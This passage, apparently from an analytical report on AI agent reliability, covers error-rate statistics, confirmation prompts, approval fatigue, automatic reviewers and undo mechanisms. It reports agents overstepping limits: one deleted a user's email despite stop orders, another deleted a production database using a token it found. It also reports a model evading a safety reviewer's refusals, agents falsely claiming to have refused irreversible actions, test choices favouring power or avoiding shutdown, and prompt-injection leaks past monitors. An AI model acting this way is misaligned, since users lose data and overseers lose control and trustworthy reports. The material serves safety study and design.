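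For prompt injection, n has to be the number of attacks the agent has read and resisted, because ordinary emails contain no attack. If an agent has handled 1,000 messages correctly, including ten with hidden instructions, solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate per attack. Even that bound holds only if the next attacker is no more skilful than the last ten. An attacker can also practise on a copy of the same product and wait until the agent controls something valuable. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their reliability measures, which cover only natural variation and accidental faults.

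Finally, the bound covers the number of errors, not the harm they cause. The first section imagined an agent that sends a confidential document to the wrong person once in 100,000 emails, at a cost of $5,000. Showing that this error is no more common than that would take 300,000 clean emails, or 41 years at 20 a day. A record of 1,000 emails would almost certainly look the same whether or not the agent had this flaw.

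### The user's record and the vendor's

If a million users each send 200 emails a month through a vendor's agents, the vendor can collect 300,000 emails in about an hour and more than six million in a day. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures. At one misdirected document per 100,000 emails, the agents would produce that many in less than two days. Pooled records are the only realistic way to measure such rare events directly in real use.

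The vendor still has to find the errors. It may never learn of a mistake an agent makes in a private mailbox, and people who have a bad experience may just disconnect the account. Someone also has to publish the number of errors together with the amount of use. Pan and colleagues say that records of AI failures rarely include the amount of use, so readers can't calculate an incident rate. They propose public registries of how many systems are in operation and how many hours they have run or tool calls they have completed. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks did have a known total, but the tasks came from its own employees.

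A vendor's published average failure rate would describe other people's accounts, so it might be a poor guide to an unusual mailbox. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that engineers had no method for converting a failure rate from one environment to another.

The two kinds of record are most useful together. Suppose a vendor reports an average error rate of 0.1%, made up of 90% of users who practically never see an error and 10% whose agents get 1% of emails wrong. A new user doesn't know which group they are in, so their chance of being in the unlucky one is 10%. If their first 300 emails are all correct, Bayes' theorem gives:

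0.1 × 0.99^300 / (0.1 × 0.99^300 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%

The rule of three applied to the same 300 emails would only have shown that the error rate was probably below 1%. With the vendor's figures, the user can be almost certain of being in the lucky group. This calculation works only if the vendor publishes how errors vary between users, since the average would also be 0.1% if every user had that same rate.

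### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

In a clean record, near misses look the same as successes. If an agent has a 1% chance of forwarding a private document each time it gets a certain request, a single trial will probably look fine, but a developer can estimate that chance by running the request hundreds of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures across far more requests than they test. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

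They call the chance that a particular request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of requests, such as 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each, either by running it many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.
2. Keep the ten requests with the highest probabilities, since most of the risk usually comes from a few requests.
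3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare such a request is in the sample.
4. Extend the line to estimate the worst request likely to appear among 10,000 or 100,000.

The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of measurements. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

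A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some misses were much larger. The average error across the main tests was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. More reassuringly, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they encourage a developer to release an unsafe model.

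In an experiment closer to the concerns of someone choosing an agent, the team gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for work in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. From samples in which no instructions had led the model to choose the bad option, the team forecast how often some instructions would. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But, as the team acknowledges, a model that picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question may still act differently when it has tools and a long task.

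The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test it with changing requests or with attackers who adapt to the model. It therefore helps with rare failures, but not with those caused by updates, new tasks or determined opponents. It could complement OpenAI's deployment simulation, which is not meant to measure the rarest behaviour. For now, the published accuracy figures are for single answers, so they are weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it takes 40 steps in somebody's accounts.

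### What a clean record can support

The rule of three can be combined with the expected-loss formula to find how long a record has to be. Let H be the average loss from an error after safeguards have caught some errors and corrections have recovered some of the harm. If an agent has worked for T months without an error, then:

upper bound on monthly loss ≈ 3 × H / T

The length of record needed doesn't depend on how often the agent acts, because a busier agent builds up evidence faster but also has more chances to make a mistake. The table shows how long an agent's record must stay clean before a user can be reasonably sure of losing no more than $1 a month. The losses are invented, and the figure for email uses the values from the first section.

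| Action | Average loss per error (H) | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a newsletter | $0.05 | 5 days |
| Sending a routine email | $3 | 9 months |
| Paying a bill | $500 | 125 years |

Frequency still matters, because people will accept a larger loss from an agent that saves them more work. Someone whose agent handles 600 emails a month might risk $10, which shortens the necessary record for email from nine months to 27 days. An agent that makes four payments a month saves only a few minutes, so its owner has little reason to accept a larger loss. A record can justify letting an agent handle frequent actions with small potential losses within weeks, if the user checks the results and the model stays the same. When actions are rare and the potential losses are large, the record grows too slowly to show that an agent is good, though it can reveal a bad one.

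Limiting the harm each error can do is much quicker than waiting for a longer record. If the card issuer refused any payment above $20, the record needed for bills would fall from 125 years to five, though few users will have the same model for five years.

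## Does asking the user before risky actions prevent harm?

A spending cap limits the cost of a wrong payment, but it applies to right and wrong payments alike. The user can often tell them apart, which is why most agents ask for confirmation before risky actions. Confirmation also works from the first day, without years of clean records. In the expected-loss formula, it raises c, the share of errors caught before they take effect, but only if the agent asks and the user notices that something is wrong. Most of the figures developers publish are about whether the agent asks.

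### Choosing the actions and training the agent

For Operator, its early browser agent, OpenAI listed the tasks users might set and the actions each task would involve. It sorted them by how much harm they could do and how easily the harm could be reversed. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, going to the checkout and paying. Searching doesn't commit the user to anything, so the agent needs to ask only before it completes the purchase. OpenAI also required confirmation for actions such as sending emails and deleting calendar events, and ruled out some tasks, including trading stocks. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page.

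A browser agent has to recognise what a click will do, because a button marked "Submit" may start a search or send a payment. A fixed list of forbidden buttons would not work well, so OpenAI trains the model to ask the user before risky actions. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to follow a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and a separate confirmation policy. The developer of each product writes the confirmation policy into the standing instructions, so OpenAI can change it without retraining the model, and a developer can make an agent ask more or less often. Dots have their own policy for agents that start work without a request.

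### How often agents ask

Confirmation recall is the share of actions needing approval for which the agent asks. In January 2025, OpenAI reported an average recall of 92% for Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories. It also said its safeguards, mainly confirmations, had reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. If confirmations alone had achieved that, users would have had to catch about 98% of the errors the agent showed them (0.90 ÷ 0.92). The 90% is best read as an estimate for a very attentive user.

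Later results come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers Operator's successor, and from the GPT-5.6 card.

| System | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | 92% | not reported | not reported |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 93% | 98% | 99% |

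The general score hardly moved in 18 months, although the models became far more capable. The test may be part of the reason, since OpenAI warned that many of ChatGPT agent's apparent failures were grading errors and that its 91% score was too low. The tests may also have changed between cards, so differences of a point or two mean little. Even at Sol's 98% recall for financial transactions, an agent that pays four bills a month would make about one payment a year without asking.

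The GPT-6 Astra card has outcome figures, which are closer to what a user cares about. For dots, OpenAI used a harder selection of the simulated office tasks described earlier, along with the dots' own policy, and found severe misbehaviour in 0.84% of cases. This figure does not isolate the effect of asking, because a generally more careful model also causes less harm.

### Whether the user notices

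If r is confirmation recall and d is the share of errors that the user notices when asked, then:

c = r × d

Assuming d is 0.8, Sol's general score of 0.93 gives a c of 0.74, so about a quarter of errors still take effect. The table applies the formula to the invented agent from the first section, which makes two errors a month in 200 emails.

| Recall (r) | Errors noticed (d) | Errors caught (c) | Expected monthly loss |
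|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.74 | $5.12 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | $4.00 |
| 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 | $2.33 |
| 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.42 | $11.63 |

Perfect recall would save this user about a dollar a month, and closer attention would save almost three. The formula is also slightly optimistic because it assumes that the agent is as likely to ask about a wrong action as about a right one. An agent that wrongly believes it already has permission won't ask when the user most needs it to.

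The value of 0.45 in the last row comes from an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Eighty volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's original instructions. Four groups of 20 saw different amounts of information.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
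|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the experiment, volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt caught fewer than half of the unsafe requests. Many of these requests were hard to spot because the violation depended on something the agent had done several steps earlier. A wrong amount on an invoice would probably be easier to catch. But half of all requests in the experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Someone whose agent is right 99 times out of 100 has much less reason to look closely.

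In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of these overreaching actions. They allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport 88% of the time and a public post about their travels 21% of the time. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, and nobody's money or reputation was at stake, so the 40.3% doesn't measure inattention alone. It does show that an approval step will not keep an agent to its task if the user finds its suggestions plausible.

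### Approval fatigue

People also pay less attention the more often an agent asks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says that over time people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The 93% rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful person supervising a good agent would also approve most of what it proposed.

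Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had given up reviewing requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for example by showing a command but not its effect on the files.

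A developer who responds to every incident by adding another question may make the agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that questions about routine actions use up attention that users need for questions about dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 500 actions a week and ten are wrong. If it asks about the 50 riskiest, which include eight of the errors, and the user notices 80% of those, they catch about six. If it asks about all 500 and the tired user notices 30% of the errors, they catch three.

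### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, which uses another model in place of most questions to the user. By November 12, 2026, it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the classifier that a bad action was fine, and the text of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. The classifier then works through these steps:

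1. It works out what the action would really do. If the agent has written a script and wants to run it, the classifier examines the script.
2. It compares the action with more than 20 rules against things like destroying data, sending it to outsiders or weakening security, and checks for exceptions.
3. It decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

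For example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Auto mode would block that cancellation because the job might have belonged to someone else.

To save time, the classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check that is biased towards blocking. It reasons at length only about actions that fail this check. Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

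| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all questions, and arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. The volunteers in the approval experiment missed 24% to 55% of unsafe requests, but their task was too different to compare people fairly with classifiers.

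In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. OpenAI found a similar weakness in Auto-review, the separate model that checks dots' actions. OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer authorised, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. Auto-review generally performed well but did slightly worse when the authorisation was ambiguous. A user can often settle such doubts in a few seconds, so it would make sense to save questions for these cases. Claude Code instead sends the refusal back to the agent, which looks for a safer method, and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

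A refusal is useful only if the agent accepts it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an Auto-review refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating nearly the same command. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer, while Astra did neither.

### The lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to look through her inbox. According to her account, quoted by Willison (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting her email anyway. Her screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

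Yue had tried the same routine on a small test inbox, where it worked well. She concluded that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the harness compacts the context by replacing the older part with a shorter summary. Yue said her instruction was lost in this step. After that, the model's context would have included the unfinished task of clearing the inbox but not the instruction to wait.

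This explanation is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis and is incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she told another user she had earlier deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new orders to stop. Whatever the full cause, her success with the test inbox was evidence about a short task under different conditions from those in the real inbox.

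### Stated rules and enforced checks

Yue's instruction was a stated rule, a sentence in the model's context that the model is supposed to follow. An enforced check is software outside the model that holds a tool call until the user approves it. If OpenClaw's harness had required a click before every deletion, the emails would have been safe even if compaction had erased the whole conversation. A token without permission to delete would have been safer still, and it would have been enough because Yue wanted only suggestions.

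UK AISI's hacking tests of Astra showed that stated rules change behaviour. OpenAI's confirmation policy is also a stated rule, and the 93% measures how reliably a model follows it after being trained to. But a model can overlook, misread or lose track of a stated rule, and an attacker can try to override it.

Users cannot easily tell which of their rules the software can enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules in them matched one of the product's built-in controls, depending on how close the match had to be. "Never run npm publish", a command that releases software to the public, has a match because the program can block that exact command. "Never put customer secrets in logs" has none, because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. Both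 rules look equally firm in the file, and the developer gets no sign that only the first can become a built-in block.

The same divide applies to a mailbox. Software can enforce "ask before emailing a new address" by comparing the recipient with a list, but enforcing "ask before sending anything my sister would find hurtful" requires another model's judgement. An enforced check on every outgoing email would flag every risky one, but it would also ask about all the harmless ones, which would bring back the fatigue.

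More sophisticated checks can be selective. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files, so it can detect when an attachment contains data the user wanted to keep private. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the software blocked whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess, one agent completed an unsafe action in 5.0% of cases, down from 43.3%, with a small loss of legitimate work. These results come from the designers' own benchmark, and the monitor works only with tools whose effects it can observe.

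### Asking without defeating the purpose

Confirmations take up some of the time that agents are meant to save. The median decision took 33 seconds with the most effective prompt in the experiment. At that rate, approving 200 emails a month would take an hour and 50 minutes. With the ordinary prompt, participants missed more than half of the unsafe requests, and 200 approvals would still take 54 minutes. A user whose agent saves only a few hours a month would lose a large part of that time.

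But the objection applies much more strongly to some questions than to others. The value of asking once is roughly:

value of a question = p × d × loss avoided

If an agent makes an error in 1% of actions and the user notices 76% of those errors, as in the best group, asking before sending an email saves about 8 cents on average when an error would cost $10. Asking before a payment saves $3.80 on average when an error would cost $500. Each question takes 33 seconds, an interruption most people would accept for the payment but resent for the email.

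Asking less often is therefore a good reply to the objection, but people may not answer the remaining questions any better. In Yan's simulated day, one group had an automatic reviewer that cut the questions from 18 to ten while still showing participants all seven cases of overreach. They approved 46.1% of them, slightly more than people who had to answer every question. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Given a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They answered about 11 questions on average but approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so they can't show how much asking fewer questions would help someone who had been approving requests for months.

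Grouping requests also saves time, but it works best when the actions don't depend on each other. A user can approve 40 newsletter deletions from one list because a mistake about one newsletter doesn't affect the rest. In a chain of steps, an early mistake spoils everything after it. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it completes the whole chain correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Seven of the eight people interviewed for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) disliked confirming only at the end, because they had to search the whole history for the error and then redo the work. The paper proposes placing checks according to the agent's accuracy and the time it takes to check, diagnose, correct and repeat the work. A single check at the end is also too late if one of the steps was sending an email.

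Showing the exact change also seems to help, since unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% to 43.3%, but the final step may look harmless. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. The most effective prompt put the user's original restriction at the top and stated that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows. It did better than a full log of the same facts, but the difference could have been due to chance. Where a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw this prompt or the full log.

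## Which actions can be undone, and how?

In the approval experiment, even people who saw the clearest prompt let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so some wrong actions will take effect however often an agent asks for approval. How much harm remains depends on whether anyone can undo them. A user can restore a deleted paragraph in seconds, but once a stranger has read a medical letter, nobody can reverse the disclosure. In the expected-loss formula, undoing an action raises u, the share of the harm removed afterwards.

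### Four classes of action

| Class | Everyday example | Result of undoing it | What can prevent that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored exactly | editing a file that has a saved version | the file returns to its earlier state | nobody saved the earlier version |
| Offset by a compensating action | booking a hotel room | the user cancels, perhaps for a fee | the cancellation deadline has passed |
| Held back before it takes effect | an email that waits ten minutes before it goes out | nobody receives it | the user notices too late |
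| No undo | sending information that someone has read | at best, an apology or a correction | not applicable |

A compensating action offsets an earlier action that can't be erased. Cancelling a hotel booking, for example, usually leaves the user close to where they started, though the hotel may keep a fee and may have already turned another guest away.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, the person undoing the action must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Suppose an agent puts a wrong price in a shared price list, and a colleague sends a customer a quotation based on it. Restoring yesterday's version corrects the list but not the quotation.

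*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats a sent email as something the sender can offset with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Each view fits a different kind of harm. A correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time but none of the damage from sending a confidential attachment.

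An action's name doesn't always tell you whether it can be undone. Closing a browser tab, for example, can be harmless or destroy an hour's work, depending on the browser and the website. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

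Irreversible actions are probably a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions it studied appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry classifies 115 of 536 tools, or 21%, as irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the first counts actions and the second counts tools, and agents may use harmless tools such as search far more often than irreversible ones. Even at 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week would take about eight irreversible ones.

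### Saved copies, transactions and staged changes

The simplest way to undo a change is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the data at a particular moment. The harness copies the file before the agent edits it and restores that copy if the user objects. A version history is a series of such copies.

Restoring a snapshot can erase edits that someone else has made to the file since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later legitimate edit, and then tried to remove only the agent's work. Restoring the snapshot erased the later edit in every case. They also tested a program that compared the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes. It kept the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. A user who finds an agent's mistake a week later should therefore check what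 else has changed before restoring a snapshot.

Databases have a stronger mechanism, the transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do:

1. The program opens a transaction and makes its changes provisionally.
2. It checks the result.
3. It either commits, which makes the changes permanent, or rolls back, which discards them all.

A rollback can undo a database change only before the change is committed. One database tool in Waghmare and Sufi's tests committed each update before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command couldn't undo it. Transactions also rarely extend beyond one company's systems. For example, a hotel and a bank won't both keep a transaction open while a user decides whether to travel.

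Staging applies the same idea to ordinary actions. The agent places its changes in a queue, and they take effect only when the user releases them or a timer runs out. Delayed emails use a timer, as do soft deletes, in which a service hides an item at once but erases it only after a set period. A timer doesn't interrupt the user as a confirmation does, but the action goes ahead if the user doesn't check in time.

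### Undoing a trip in reverse order

The usual way to undo a task that spans several companies is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 for long-running database work. Each step has a compensating action prepared in advance. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a conference trip for May 12–14, and the agent misreads the month as March. The prices in this example are invented.

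| Step | What the agent does | Prepared compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calendar | adds an entry for March 12–14 | delete the entry | nothing |
| 2. Email | tells a colleague the dates | send a correction | the colleague has read the wrong dates |
| 3. Hotel | reserves a room | cancel the reservation | nothing, if the deadline has not passed |
| 4. Payment | prepays $400 | request a refund | a $40 fee |

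The user spots the wrong month after the payment. The harness then works backwards:

1. It requests a refund against the reservation number, and the hotel returns $360.
2. It cancels the reservation.
3. It sends the colleague a correction.
4. It deletes the calendar entry.

The order in which the harness undoes steps matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the reservation first, the hotel's system might no longer find the booking to refund. If it sent the correction first and the cancellation then failed, the colleague would have a second wrong message. A compensating action can fail too, so the harness has to record which ones succeeded and retry the rest without asking for the same refund twice. Whether the hotel owes a refund depends on its terms and the law.

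The agent could have avoided one of the leftovers by sending the email last, because the user would have caught the error before the agent emailed the colleague. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing steps that are hard to undo, since even good planning can't recall an email that has arrived.

Users often want to change only part of a plan. Zhai and colleagues propose undoing only the earliest step that conflicts with the new request and the steps after it. If the dates were right but the user wanted a different hotel, the agent would reverse the payment and the reservation and leave the calendar and the email alone. In 1,008 runs on simulated tasks, including travel, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of starting again, and the agent discarded about a fifteenth as much completed work. The rule assumes that going back further never costs less, which is reasonable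 for most trips.

### GoEX: checking the result instead of the plan

With most safeguards, the user has to judge an action before it happens. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the outcome, especially when the alternative is reading code. The GoEX program, from the University of California, Berkeley, carries out a model's actions and lets the user inspect them afterwards. Where possible, the user can undo an action. Otherwise, GoEX relies on "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach.

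For web services such as the messaging app Slack, GoEX keeps the user's credentials on the user's own device. It searches the request for the name of a service and releases only the matching credential, so a request to send a Slack message doesn't give the agent access to the user's bank account. The model then writes the command or picks one from a list that a developer has approved, and GoEX runs it in an isolated container.

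To undo the command, GoEX looks in a table of known reversals. If it finds none, it asks the model to write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. That is a sensible way to build a table for many users, but it is less reassuring for the user whose data is affected by the one failure. Reversing "send a message" can also take more detail than "delete a message", because a deletion command may also specify how many messages to delete. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the commands in it.

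Databases and files each have two options:

| | Reversal written by the model | Stored versions |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | the model writes a command to undo the change, and GoEX tries it on a small mock database | GoEX holds the transaction open until the user commits or rolls back |
| Files | GoEX tries the change and its reversal on a duplicate of the folder and compares the contents | Git, a program that tracks versions of files, restores the earlier one |
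| Main drawback | the reversal may be wrong | holding a transaction open slows the database, and large folders take a lot of storage |

The model also creates the mock database and writes the file test, so it may repeat a misunderstanding in the test meant to expose it. Stored versions avoid this problem. Git tracks only the folder where it is set up, so GoEX confines the agent to that folder.

GoEX can't undo every email action. It could save a copy of a message before deleting it, but a copy doesn't help when an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, which is the paper's own opening example. The fallback is to let the agent read mail but not send it, which prevents that mistake but also stops the agent from sending emails the user wants sent. The search for service names is also crude, because a request that says "leave my bank account alone" contains the word "bank" and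 could release the credential the user wanted to protect. Patil and colleagues concede that checking afterwards doesn't suit everything. They suggest that tasting a cake is better than checking the recipe, but that for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

Patil and colleagues also suggest that services offer a "dry run", which previews the effect of a command without carrying it out. Their paper describes a design but reports no recovery rates.

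### How often recovery works

Later research still has few such figures. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, found that systems had become better at detecting problems than at undoing the consequences. It also found no targets for how quickly an agent should recover or how much recent work it may lose, though both are standard in data backup.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, August 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It studies agents that modify their own harness, for example by changing a setting or adding a tool. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the old value can't be recovered from the new one, so the agent has to save the 30 before making the change. Sah and colleagues gave a model 600 tasks of this kind, had it write a recovery program for each change, and tested the programs from many starting states.

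The model made 478 useful changes, but its recovery program failed for 197 of them, or 41%. Telling the model in general terms what had gone wrong and letting it try again helped it repair none of them. Showing it exactly where the recovered state differed from the original helped it repair 38. It could not repair most of the rest because the recovery language had no commands for tasks such as restoring files or putting steps back in order. When Sah and colleagues added those commands, the model repaired 180 of the 197 with only the general feedback, raising the share of useful changes with a working undo from 59% to 96%. Outside the laboratory, an agent likewise cannot cancel a booking through a service that offers no way to cancel.

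Ordinary snapshots still did better than EvoUndo in a separate comparison. When later changes affected other parts of the system, snapshots recovered all 300 cases and EvoUndo recovered 243. When they affected the same part, snapshots recovered 159 and EvoUndo 131. So a saved copy is the better choice wherever someone can make one. None of these rates apply to a user's mailbox or bank account, because the experiments did not model outside services.

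Outside services also complicate the common repair of returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint and letting it continue from there. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's context doesn't reverse the effects of its actions. An email it sent stays sent, for example, and an agent that no longer has a record of sending the email may send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several new systems that address this by keeping a separate list of outside actions already taken.

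Another approach is to refuse any action with no known way to undo it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches a hand-written table for a way to reverse each proposed action, scores that method by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. In simulated airline work, this improved the task scores of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but two stronger models did worse. Across three kinds of work and six models, scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations, and one model's retail score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Task scores don't measure prevented harm, but they do show where the policy hinders legitimate work, plenty of which is irreversible.

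### The time it takes to notice

A working undo is useless after it expires. The undo window is the time after an action during which the user can still reverse it. If the chance of noticing an error is the same in every hour, the delay before someone notices follows an exponential distribution, and:

share undone in time = 1 − e^(−w/m)

Here w is the undo window and m is the average delay before anyone notices.

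| Undo window | Average delay of two days | Average delay of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 48 hours | 63% | almost 100% |
| 7 days | 97% | almost 100% |
| 30 days | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days lets people undo nearly all mistaken deletions, while a 30-second delay on outgoing email lets them stop only about one mistaken email in 6,000. The short delay helps people who write their own email, because they often spot a mistake just after pressing "send", but it does little for someone whose agent sends email while they sleep.

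Undoing an action in time may still recover only part of the loss. Suppose a user can cancel a booking within 48 hours for a 90% refund. With an average delay of two days, the chance of cancelling in time is 0.63, so u is 0.63 × 0.9, or 0.57.

Assuming that the time to notice an error follows an exponential distribution overstates the benefit of long undo windows, because some errors come to light within minutes and others never do. If nobody ever notices a fifth of the errors, people can undo at most 80% of them, even with a permanent archive. False reports from agents make errors harder to notice. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

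Shortening the delay can be as effective as lengthening the window. If an immediate alert cuts the average delay from two days to one hour, a 48-hour window becomes an excellent safeguard instead of a fair one. But the alert has to come while the window is open. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B often mentioned another possible match, but only in its final message, after it had carried out the cancellation.

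### The deleted company database

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the event the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, before anyone had recovered the data. By his account, he was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway.

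The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. One command erased the volume in nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. The volume held the live data, and Railway stored its routine backups in the same volume.

The newest backup Crane could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

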